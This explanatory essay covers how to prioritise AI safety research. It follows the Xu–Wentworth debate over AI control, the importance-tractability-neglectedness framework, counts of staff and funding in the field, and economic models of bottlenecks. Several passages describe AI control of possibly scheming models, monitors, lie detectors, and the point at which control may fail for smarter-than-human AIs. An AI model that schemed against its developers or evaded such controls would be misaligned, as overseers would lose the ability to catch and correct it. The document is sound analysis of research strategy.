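# Bottlenecks or marginal value: how to prioritise AI safety research

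## The disagreement and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. The field has many more open problems than people, and researchers disagree about how to choose among them. Some hold that a project matters only if it addresses a bottleneck, the part of the problem that currently limits the outcome. Others hold that effort should go wherever one more researcher or one more dollar would reduce the risk most, even if the reduction is small.

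Two researchers argued over these positions in the autumn of 2024 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's informal debate. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, wrote a short post titled *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. Xu argued that too few alignment researchers were working on control, and that roughly half of them should be. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that Xu was judging research by the wrong standard. The argument that followed ran to only a handful of comments, in which each man stated his general view of what makes research worth doing.

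### Who the two are

Xu was not recruiting for his own line of work. His interview on the AI research podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023) was about mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a neural network reaches its output by an unusual internal route. Such a route may be a sign that the network is misbehaving even if the output looks normal. Xu had also co-written *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper on heuristic arguments, which are meant to make precise what a "mechanism" inside a network is. In September 2024, shortly before the exchange, he posted on estimating tail risk, the probability that a neural network does something rare and catastrophic.

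All this is ambitious alignment research. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the organisation's programme as finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do, then using them to detect and address misalignment. The director presents this as an attack on "the core difficulties in alignment". Xu told one commenter that he spent most of his time trying to advance this agenda and had some hope of solving "the entire problem" through it.

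Wentworth works on the theory of how minds represent the world. With "natural latents", he tries to specify when two agents that model the same world will end up with the same concepts, so that a word like "tree" refers to the same thing for both. Xu called the questions interesting and thought the approach might help explain how agents manage to communicate at all, but said he was unlikely to join the project. Both men are theorists and neither worked on control, which is perhaps why the argument moved quickly from control to how to choose a research problem.

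### Alignment and control

AI alignment means making AI systems that try to do what their developers or users intend. AI control means keeping the use of AI systems safe even if they are misaligned and work against their developers. Alignment researchers want an AI that has no wish to cause harm, while control researchers assume it might and look for ways people can still use it safely for productive work.

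Xu compared the two to the choices of a hedge fund that worries about employees stealing its trading strategies and starting a rival firm. The fund can hire people who care about working there and make it a pleasant place to work, and it can also make theft difficult. Xu argued that people at every other fund would think it foolish to do only the first, and that AI developers should likewise work on both.

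He defined alignment as the task of ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that control then looks like a part of alignment, since people presumably also want to be safe when an AI misbehaves. Shah suggested talking about what the AI is *trying* to do instead. He also objected that much research serves both alignment and control, a point that bears more directly on Xu's proposal. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, can help a developer build an aligned AI or catch a misaligned one, so it is not obvious how someone counting researchers in each field should classify it.

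Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the nonprofit whose work on control had prompted the post, agreed with Shah that sorting research topics into two bins is not very productive. Under Xu's post, he explained that the terms separate two reasons for thinking an AI is safe to use, either that it *wouldn't* do anything bad or that it *couldn't* do so without getting caught. This seems the clearest way to draw the distinction. It matters most when an AI is scheming, or deliberately deceiving its developers in pursuit of its own goals, because then the first reason has failed.

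### The AIs in question

Whether control is worth much depends on how capable the AI is, so people in this debate need words for two stages of progress.

Early transformative AI is AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, including safety research. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. There is a good deal of room between them, and Greenblatt, when another commenter asked which systems he had in mind for control, described three levels:

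- systems about as smart as a decent software engineer, but fast and very knowledgeable, which could speed up research and development tenfold;
- systems that beat top human scientists at almost everything, though their underlying intelligence is perhaps similar;
- systems somewhat smarter than any human.

Greenblatt thought control would probably be breaking down by the last of these, unless it turned out to be quite easy or developers did it very well. The first two fit the definition of early transformative AI. Superintelligence lies beyond all three. A supporter of control research can therefore accept that control will not restrain a superintelligence and still think the research is valuable, provided that the earlier systems do something useful while control holds. Xu mainly had in mind using them for more research on alignment and control.

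### What Xu proposed

Xu called control "a tractable and neglected intervention that can make AI go a lot better". A problem is tractable if extra resources would solve a good share of it, and neglected if few resources already go to it. He said researchers should move from alignment to control until one more unit of research in either area would lower P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, by the same amount.

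This rule uses marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of effort, given the effort already being spent. Marginal value is different from a field's total value. Alignment research could be worth far more in total than control research, but one more person could still do more good in control, because thousands of hours have already gone into the more promising ideas in alignment and few into those in control.

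A small example with invented figures shows how the rule works. Suppose that one more researcher in control would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, and that one more in alignment would lower it by 0.01. Moving a person from alignment to control then gives up 0.01 and gains 0.02. The next move gains a little less, because the best openings in control go first, and gives up a little more, because alignment has lost someone useful. At some point the two figures meet, and no further move in either direction helps. In symbols, if R(a, c) is the probability of catastrophe with *a* researchers on alignment and *c* on control, the rule is to divide a fixed number of people so that

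∂R/∂a = ∂R/∂c.

The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Without diminishing returns, there may be no balance to find. If the tenth researcher on a problem achieves more than the first nine combined, moving people one at a time and checking whether results improve can lead to the wrong allocation.

The rule also accounts for opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of the same effort. In the example, this is the 0.01 percentage points that the researcher would have contributed by staying in alignment. Under Xu's rule, control research has to do more good than the work the researcher gives up.

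Xu's self-described naive guess was that the right balance between alignment and control research among his readers was close to 50/50. From this he estimated a chance of about 45% that a given reader working on alignment would do better to switch to control. He didn't show his calculation, but the two numbers are consistent. If a tenth of his readers were already doing control research, 40 of the other 90 in every hundred would have to switch to reach an even split, which is 44%.

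The rule and the guess deserve different amounts of confidence, since someone can fully accept the rule and still think the balance lies at 10% or 80%. An even split is quite a strong claim. In a common simple model of diminishing returns, every doubling of a field's staff reduces risk by the same amount. Under that model, an even split is right only if a doubling in control is worth exactly as much as a doubling in alignment, and Xu did not argue for that. The number also depends on how control research is defined. Greenblatt guessed about 20% of the field's effort for a narrower sort that assumes nothing about the AI's inner workings.

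### Wentworth's objection

An aside by Xu caught Wentworth's attention. Xu had blamed the neglect of control on the idea of a "pivotal act", a single action that settles by itself whether the development of AI goes well. Xu thought this idea was mistaken, and offered the analogy that a sum of many numbers can be large even when no single number is.

Wentworth thought this was the centre of the disagreement and reflected a general difference in how the two men approach problems. He recalled an earlier discussion in which Xu had seemed to count safety work as useful if it would "contribute some marginal value", whereas Wentworth would have asked whether it would "address a bottleneck". He also noticed that Xu had called control tractable and neglected but had not called it important. Importance here means how much good it would do to solve a problem completely.

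Wentworth granted that small numbers can add up to a large one, but thought they seldom do in practice. He appealed to the 80/20 rule, the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of an effect, and added that "everything has bottlenecks all the time". He called work that does not address a bottleneck "approximately useless". He ranked importance first among the three criteria, so he thought a thousand people who each have a low chance of solving a major bottleneck will usually do more good than a thousand who make steady progress on a neglected problem that is not a bottleneck. He called Xu's outlook an "epsilon fallacy", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

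The complaint about the missing word is weaker than it looks, because Xu had said in the same sentence that control can make AI go "a lot better", which implies that it is important, and he had gone on to say why. The larger claim is about bottlenecks. Wentworth put it "somewhat more precisely" in a parenthesis, writing that *marginal* work is approximately useless if it does not address something that is a bottleneck *on current margins*. This is already a claim about marginal value, namely that it is close to zero for most safety work and that nearly all of it is in a few areas. Someone who followed Xu's rule and believed this would send everyone to those areas, just as Wentworth would.

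### Xu's answer

Xu replied that Wentworth had the wrong model of importance. If the aim is to make a sum small, effort should go where it reduces the sum fastest, whatever the size of the individual terms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one danger contributes 20 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe and another contributes 4. If a year's work would take 0.1 points off the larger danger and 0.5 off the smaller, the year is better spent on the smaller one. The larger danger is more important in the sense defined above, but its size doesn't determine which danger to spend the year on.

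Xu also responded to the charge of fallacy by saying that it is as much a mistake to assume any sufficiently huge problem is worth a try as to assume any reduction in risk, however tiny, is worth working on.

Xu also doubted that anyone can reliably find a bottleneck by thinking, in a project with so much technical and philosophical uncertainty, and the rest of the exchange was about this. He agreed that seeing a bottleneck is very valuable if there is one, but he read the historical record as favouring people who try many things and see what works. When researchers have only a broad spread of guesses about where the bottleneck lies, work on any of the candidates has some value, because success removes a candidate and failure is evidence that the obstacle is there. Xu said that anyone who believes they have found the bottleneck should work on it, and he took Wentworth to be doing that.

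Wentworth conceded part of this. He wrote that "We don't have enough information to know where the bottlenecks are yet" is a reasonable reply in general, but he thought that researchers do have enough in the case of AI safety. Xu suggested that their real disagreement was about how to tell when you have enough information. He also agreed outright that working on bottlenecks is better than working on anything else. By then he was arguing for control partly as exploration, because so little work had gone into it that more would help show where the bottlenecks are.

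### What the exchange leaves open

By the end of the exchange, Wentworth and Xu disagreed less than the phrase "approximately useless" suggests, and their remaining differences were mostly over questions that a comment thread could not settle. Wentworth ranked importance above tractability and neglectedness, while Xu cared about marginal value, a single rate that depends on all three. If the three criteria multiply together to give marginal value, as they do in the framework they come from, it is unclear what it means for one to count for more.

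Bottlenecks exist only in some kinds of problem. On a production line, the slowest machine sets the output, so improving any other machine doesn't raise it. Road safety is different, since seat belts and speed limits each save lives without the other. Wentworth wrote as if AI safety resembled the production line, and Xu as if it might well resemble road safety. Neither had much space to explain why.

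Even if there is a bottleneck, somebody has to find it, and confident people disagree about where it is. If the title of Charbel Raphael's post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is right, the bottleneck lies outside the work of both Xu and Wentworth. The exchange contains no test for telling a correct diagnosis from a merely confident one before somebody has solved the problem.

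They also did not settle how long partial work stays useful. Xu thought everything in this area comes in degrees, and that a partly aligned AI that people can safely use for research is therefore worth having. But if control stops working once AIs are somewhat smarter than people, the value of control depends heavily on whether the research done under it still applies to later systems.

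## Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a measure of marginal value

Wentworth and Xu both took their vocabulary from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, devised a way of comparing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, usually called the ITN framework. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers with social impact, then developed it further with staff at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability", but the ideas are the same.

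80,000 Hours turned the framework into a formula by redefining tractability. It replaced a qualitative score with the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources they spend on it. This change allows the three factors to be multiplied together to give marginal value. 80,000 Hours credited Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute in particular with help on the design.

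### The formula

Let I be the good that a complete solution would do, and let p(r) be the share of the problem solved with total resources r, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). If the problem currently receives resources R, the good done so far is I·p(R). The good done by one more unit is the slope of that curve:

marginal value = I · p′(R).

Neglectedness has not come into it yet. To bring it in, measure resources as a multiple of their present level, s = r/R, so that s is 1 today and 2 after a doubling. The chain rule then splits the slope in two:

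p′(R) = (dp/ds at s = 1) · (1/R).

The first part is tractability, T, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. The second is neglectedness, N, the proportional increase that one more unit represents. If 500 researchers work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1/500, or 0.2%. The full formula is

marginal value = I · T · N.

The units confirm that nothing has gone missing:

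(good done / share solved) × (share solved / proportional increase) × (proportional increase / extra researcher) = good done / extra researcher.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. If two problems differ by four points or more, which is at least a factor of 100, it treats the gap as reasonably good evidence that the higher-scoring problem is the better choice. It treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more effective to work on than another. 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the real differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

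### Logarithmic returns

The formula holds for any smooth curve, but using it to give advice requires a guess about the curve's shape. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish, most likely logarithmically. If so, each doubling of resources achieves the same amount, as in the simple model used above for Xu's even split. In symbols, p′(R) = a/R for some constant a, so tractability is R · a/R = a however large the field grows, and crowding affects marginal value only through 1/R.

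If solving a problem is worth 10,000 units of good and a = 0.05, one more researcher adds 10,000 × 0.05 / 500 = 1 unit when 500 people already work on it, but only 0.1 units when 5,000 do. The 4,500 people who joined in between added about 1,150 units, or 0.26 each on average, more than twice what the next person would add. A field's average output per researcher is therefore a poor guide to what another researcher would add.

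The doubling version of tractability has a small bias of the same kind. Going from 500 researchers to 1,000 solves about 3.5% of the problem, an average of 0.69 units per new researcher, but the first new researcher adds a full unit. The bias is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it doesn't change their ranking. It can change the ranking of two problems whose returns curves have different shapes.

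Returns diminish because people take the best opportunities first, but this doesn't explain why they would be logarithmic. A better argument is that we don't know how much effort a problem will take to solve. If nobody knows the amount even to the nearest power of ten, it is about as likely to lie between 500 and 1,000 units of effort as between 1,000 and 2,000, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. This holds even for a problem where partial progress has no value, because 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction.

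The logarithmic curve can't hold for fields of every size. At a = 0.05, a complete solution would take about 29 doublings, which would turn 500 researchers into about 240 billion. The curve also falls to minus infinity as the number of researchers approaches zero. The model is an approximation for a field that already exists and might grow or shrink by a factor of a few.

### Whether to split the estimate in three

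Some of the framework's users in effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, now criticise it. One complaint is that the formula is empty. "Proportional increase" appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels out, and any other quantity could replace it without changing the answer. Anyone who knows what doubling the number of people would achieve, and how many people there are now, can already estimate what one more person would achieve.

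These critics would define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Tractability then depends on neglectedness, but also on political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and how much coordination a solution needs. Where possible, they would skip the three factors and estimate the cost-effectiveness of the work directly. For example, an analyst can compare two ways of distributing malaria nets using the cost of each and the number of deaths it averts, without knowing the world's total spending on malaria.

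Direct estimates are possible for research too, at least in hindsight. The economist Lant Pritchett put the cost of all the world's economists at about $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over fifty years, and the gain from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists raised the chance of that change by 4 percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, a better return than one of the best-tested direct aid programmes achieved. But this is the average return on the whole profession, which is weak evidence of what one more economist would add. Similarly, an argument that AI safety research as a whole has been worth its cost is weak evidence of the value of additional research.

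80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist. It built the framework for cases where they don't, and gives original research as an example, since nobody knows how long a discovery will take. Defenders add that the framework's separate questions are easier to answer. Few people could say how much good another $1,000 does in technical AI safety, but more may have a rough idea of how good a full solution would be, how much doubling the field would help, and how much money the field gets now.

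That reply is only partly convincing, because guessing what a doubling would do requires some idea of how much work the whole problem needs, and people disagree about that. The split is still useful in practice if returns are close to logarithmic, because tractability then stays roughly constant as the field grows. Someone who has made a careful guess at tractability once can keep it and update only the number of people in the field.

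### Where one problem ends and another begins

Almost any problem can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Suppose charities already spend billions on poverty, and someone picks out a single poor person who receives no help. The ratio of importance to resources for helping that person is infinite, although helping them may be no more cost-effective than helping anyone else in poverty. Tractability also cannot be measured properly when spending is zero, because the first dollar is an infinite proportional increase. 80,000 Hours avoids the most extreme results by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

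Unless the number of people working on a problem is close to zero, redrawing the problem's boundaries doesn't change the formula's result, as long as importance and neglectedness cover the same area. If a field of 500 people splits into ten equal and independent parts, each part has a tenth of the importance and a tenth of the people, so N rises tenfold, I falls tenfold, and marginal value stays the same. The error comes from combining the importance of the whole problem with the head count of one part, which is why 80,000 Hours tells readers to assess the two together.

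Work in neighbouring fields makes neglectedness harder to measure. Much of the progress on ageing, for example, probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort on a problem and adjusts tractability to account for the rest, because doubling a small direct effort achieves less when others have already tried the promising ideas. This adjustment is sound in principle, but somebody has to estimate it, and people seem much more likely to remember how few people work directly on the problem than to remember the adjustment.

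A narrow boundary can also be the right one. Governments could spend as much on disease as they do now and still neglect vaccines, in which case vaccines would be an excellent place to put more money. Some critics conclude that neglectedness should apply to solutions instead of problems. Xu already used it that way when he called control neglected, since control is one of many approaches to AI risk.

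### When a crowded field is still a good choice

The rule of thumb that extra work does more good on a neglected problem assumes diminishing returns, but returns may increase early on. The first people in a new field often have to do groundwork before anyone can see which projects are easy. Some tools are worth building only when enough people will use them, and an organisation with an established reputation can take on riskier work than a new one. Returns can also be uneven when one part of the work limits all the others. While returns are increasing, the formula still gives the right answer, but the rule of thumb is backwards because each newcomer makes the next one more useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, and thinks this is more common within organisations than across whole problem areas.

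A broader objection is that neglectedness gets far too much weight even where returns do diminish. Returns should diminish more slowly in a large problem, because it has more easy parts to use up. Building a good system of global governance would take far more work than eliminating one parasitic disease, so the same number of people would leave governance much less crowded. In the formula this appears as higher tractability, but someone who looks only at how many people work on each problem will miss it.

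Another objection is that people may not take the best opportunities first. One critic went through a list of 76 animal charities based in Britain and counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which most effective altruists would put first among present-day animal problems. If people in a crowded field have directed their effort that badly, a newcomer who chooses well may still find excellent projects untouched. A field can also be empty because it is hopeless, and 80,000 Hours concedes that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the area for bad reasons.

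The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, but 80,000 Hours itself says that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. A difference of that size can outweigh the tenfold gap between a field of 500 and a field of 5,000. The critic concludes that people should compare pairings of a person with a cause, and that even a quick look at what someone could do in a field is better evidence than how crowded it is. He found that people instead dismissed climate change in conversation by saying little more than that it isn't very neglected.

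Replaceability is the one good defence of neglectedness. In a crowded field, somebody else would probably have done the same work a little later. This is a reason to consider neglectedness, but not to give it a third of the score. The critics seem right about how people use the framework but wrong to call neglectedness useless, since most of their objections are corrections to tractability. A researcher choosing between two areas would do well to start with how many people work in each, then spend most of the time on what the next project in each would be.

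### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the fullest recent head count. Its author searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents at each work on safety. The total was about 600 people on technical research and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with the author's estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling would have halved the marginal value of a technical researcher, other things being equal.

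These totals are rough and probably too low overall. The list contains organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many academics and several Chinese groups. It counted 10 people at one university centre, where a member estimated 18. It may have overcounted at another centre, where it listed 25 people but a colleague thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

What counts as safety work matters even more. The research consultancy Arb Research estimated FTEs for dozens of research areas in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), from public information and with about two hours spent on each entry. A selection shows how uneven the field is:

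| Research area | What the researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour through training | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a neural network | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a model in use | over 100 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
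| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Build tests for when a model is lying | 10–50 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but does not state | 20–40 |

The first row is nearly as large as the other count's total for all technical research. Most of the people in it train models at AI companies, and Arb Research says they number over 500 only "in some sense". Including them perhaps doubles the size of the field and so halves its neglectedness. By a stricter standard, the companies do rather little, since Arb Research put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers and under 1% at one of them.

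The estimate for control spans a factor of ten, so by the formula, its marginal value is uncertain by about the same factor. If we assume, purely for illustration, that doubling control research would do as much good as doubling all other technical safety research, and that the total is 600 people, then one more person in control would do between 11 and about 120 times as much good as one more person elsewhere. Chain-of-thought monitoring and lie detectors could reasonably be counted as control too, since both help people catch a misbehaving AI, and the range would then drop to between 2 and 23. Control looks neglected either way, but how neglected depends largely on what counts as control, as Shah's objection to Xu suggested.

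### How much money the field receives

Funding has grown much faster than the head counts. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform that funds safety projects, lists what the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many are best guesses based on public grant lists, job advertisements and private communications, and a few grants appear twice because funders give to one another. The $250 million listed for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate; the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI safety grants. The bulletin leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

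Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed slightly more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025.

Some smaller entries are too high. Manifund counts all $35 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) used the websites of the fund's 89 recommended grantees to classify them, and assigned 86% of the money to AI. Counting only that share would lower the total by about $5 million, which hardly matters here.

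On the 80,000 Hours scale, the growth from 2025 to 2026 lowers AI safety's neglectedness score by about one point. If returns to money are logarithmic and nothing else changed, an extra dollar in 2026 does about 30% as much good as it would have done in 2025. That is a large drop for one year, so arguments for donating made before 2026 need rechecking. The money still comes from a small group of funders. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

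A researcher choosing a project faces a different calculation from a donor. Suppose money F and people P combine into effective effort as √(F·P), a common simple model, and returns to effort are logarithmic. The marginal value of a person is then I·a/(2P), which does not depend on F. More money gives each researcher more to work with, but it also means more of the easy progress has already been made, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Head count is then the right measure of neglectedness for someone deciding where to work. Coefficient Giving describes such a field, with more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its impact.

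The new money will change the head counts too. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which the 2025 head count listed under control with ten people. A 2025 figure is therefore not enough to show that control is still neglected, because that also depends on how many people Redwood has hired since.

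## What makes one part of a problem a bottleneck

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the value of one more person working on it, but that person still has to choose which part to work on. How much a part matters depends on how the parts combine, so a part with the same figures can be a bottleneck in one kind of problem and nearly irrelevant in another.

### When the parts add up

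Wentworth explains bottlenecks with a slow computer program, an example he also uses to support his charge of an epsilon fallacy. The program has three steps and takes 100 seconds, 95 of them in the second step. A beginner makes the first step ten times faster, which saves 0.3 seconds. Halving the time of the second step would have saved 47.5 seconds. Even removing the first and third steps entirely would have saved only 5 seconds.

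Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, gives the general rule. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the running time and a programmer makes it *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p). For the two small steps together the ceiling is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times the original speed. For the main step it is 1/0.05, or 20 times.

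The law measures how much an improvement helps, but not how much work it takes. When the total time is a sum of steps, saving a second in any step reduces it by the same amount. The main step is usually the better target because it has more time to save, and because programmers tend to speed up code by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. If an afternoon's work could halve any one step, the longest step would be the best choice. If it could save a tenth of a second in any step, the choice wouldn't matter until a small step had less than that left to save. If the main step were already close to its best possible speed, the small steps would be the better choice, which was Xu's point about reducing a sum wherever it falls fastest.

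The bottleneck also changes as the work proceeds. Suppose that halving any step takes one afternoon. The first five afternoons should go to the main step, which cuts it from 95 seconds to about 3. The third step, at 4.7 seconds, is then the longest and should get the sixth afternoon, and a programmer who keeps working on the main step instead repeats the beginner's mistake.

### When the weakest part sets the result

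When the parts of a problem add up like a sum, work on even a small part achieves a little, but in other problems work on the wrong part achieves nothing. The LessWrong post *constraints and slackness reasoning exercises* uses the example of making aspirin, where each mole (a fixed number of molecules) of aspirin takes one mole of salicylic acid and one of acetic anhydride. A chemist with one mole of the acid and two of the anhydride can make one mole of aspirin. Another mole of acid would double the output, but another mole of anhydride would add nothing.

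Output here is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two quantities. In the language of optimisation, the acid is a binding constraint and the anhydride is a slack one. A constraint's shadow price is how much the best achievable result would rise if the constraint were loosened by one unit. The acid's shadow price is 1, and the anhydride's is 0, as it is for any slack constraint. A shadow price is a marginal value, so in this case "work on the bottleneck" and "work where marginal value is highest" are the same advice.

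These marginal values hold only near the current quantities. With one more mole of acid, the chemist has two moles of each ingredient, and adding more of only one no longer raises output. Someone who tested one ingredient at a time would conclude that nothing could raise output, although adding a mole of each would raise it by a mole. The same could happen in research if the solutions to two problems are useful only together. Moving researchers one at a time would then miss the best option, which is to staff both problems at the same time.

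Real constraints are rarely this strict. The aspirin post notes that a real reaction may stop before using up either ingredient, so adding more of either helps at least slightly, though adding acid helps much more. A software engineer commenting on the post described a messier case in which two services pass work back and forth. Expanding either service can make the other look like the limit, but the limit comes from how they interact.

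Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) makes a similar point about public goods, which many people contribute to and everybody shares. Economists had traditionally added the contributions together, but Hirshleifer considered cases where the smallest or the largest contribution determines the result. A city wall protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch does. But if several teams are looking for a proof of the same theorem, one success is enough, and helping the least promising team is useful only if it gives that team a chance of finding the proof first.

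### When every condition must hold

Suppose that a good outcome needs three things to go right, with independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance that all three do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. Adding five percentage points to one of the strong conditions raises this to 8.55%. Adding five points to the weak one raises it to 12.15%, a gain nine times as large. In general, if P is the product of the probabilities pᵢ, then

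∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ,

so a point is worth most where the probability is lowest.

If the improvement is proportional, this advantage disappears. Raising any one of the three probabilities by 5% of its own value takes the total to 8.505%. So whether the weak condition is a bottleneck depends on how a month of work improves a probability. If it adds a fixed number of percentage points, work on the weak condition raises the total nine times as much as work on either of the others. If it halves the chance of failure, the weak condition is also by far the best choice, since moving it from 0.1 to 0.55 brings the total to about 45%. There seems to be no general reason to expect any one of these three patterns, and a condition may well be weak because progress on it is slow.

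The ceilings are less open to argument. Perfecting both strong conditions raises the total only to 10%, while perfecting the weak one raises it to 81%. For the plan to have a good chance, somebody eventually has to strengthen the weak condition, even if the next month is better spent elsewhere.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, based a model of production on this multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and a worker's skill *q* is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Mistakes by different workers are independent. Leaving out capital, expected output is

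n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ,

where B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. With ten tasks, about 60% of the value survives if every worker has a skill of 0.95, and about 90% if every worker has a skill of 0.99.

Doing one task well is worth more when the other tasks are also done well. In the ten-task example, improving a single task from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 2.5% of the product's full value if the other nine are at 0.95, and 3.7% if they are at 0.99. Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't make up for a good one. To the extent that a hard research problem is like this, the fact that many people are working on it is weak evidence that it will be solved.

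### One scale for sums, products and weakest links

Economists put all these cases on a single scale, the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of machines, a firm that wants to keep costs down will raise its ratio of machines to labour by about σ per cent. The standard formula for two equally weighted inputs is

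Y = (½·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The table shows the output when one input stays at 1 and the other grows.

| Elasticity σ | Other input 1 | Other input 10 | Other input 100 | Other input unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (a sum) | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30.3 | no ceiling |
| 1 (a product) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
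| 0 (weakest link) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1, and complements when it is below 1. With complements, the amount of the scarce input caps output, however much there is of the other.

Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5. The running times of a program's steps add up, but their speeds are complements and combine exactly as in that row of the table. Two people who agree on every fact about a problem could therefore describe it differently, one as a sum and the other as a chain, because they measure different things.

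Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assumed an elasticity of substitution below 1 between the tasks in an economy. Under this assumption, even if machines did most tasks in unlimited amounts, the remaining tasks would keep total output finite. In their preliminary simulation, automation speeds up economic growth, but output in 2040 is only 4% higher than without the acceleration. Software makes up about 2% of US output, and in a model of this kind an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may also make AI more dangerous, since damage to one link can be very harmful. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system, even if they couldn't use it to improve the rest of the economy much.

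Some of this literature uses "bottleneck" more broadly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adopts the economist Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it. By that test both ingredients of aspirin are bottlenecks, even the one in surplus, because making unlimited aspirin requires unlimited amounts of each. Wentworth's claim was about current margins, where only the scarce ingredient is a bottleneck. An argument that some part of AI safety is essential in the long run therefore doesn't show that it is the bottleneck now.

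Measuring σ is harder than defining it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it for AI research, which uses both researchers and computing power. If these are complements, millions of automated researchers would soon be waiting for computers to run their experiments on. Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing power got cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ at 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

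They then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the weakest-link case. Computing power had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that each full-sized experiment cost more. The same 27 observations therefore show a bottleneck when the input is near-full-sized experiments but not when it is computing power. The data are also rough, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year.

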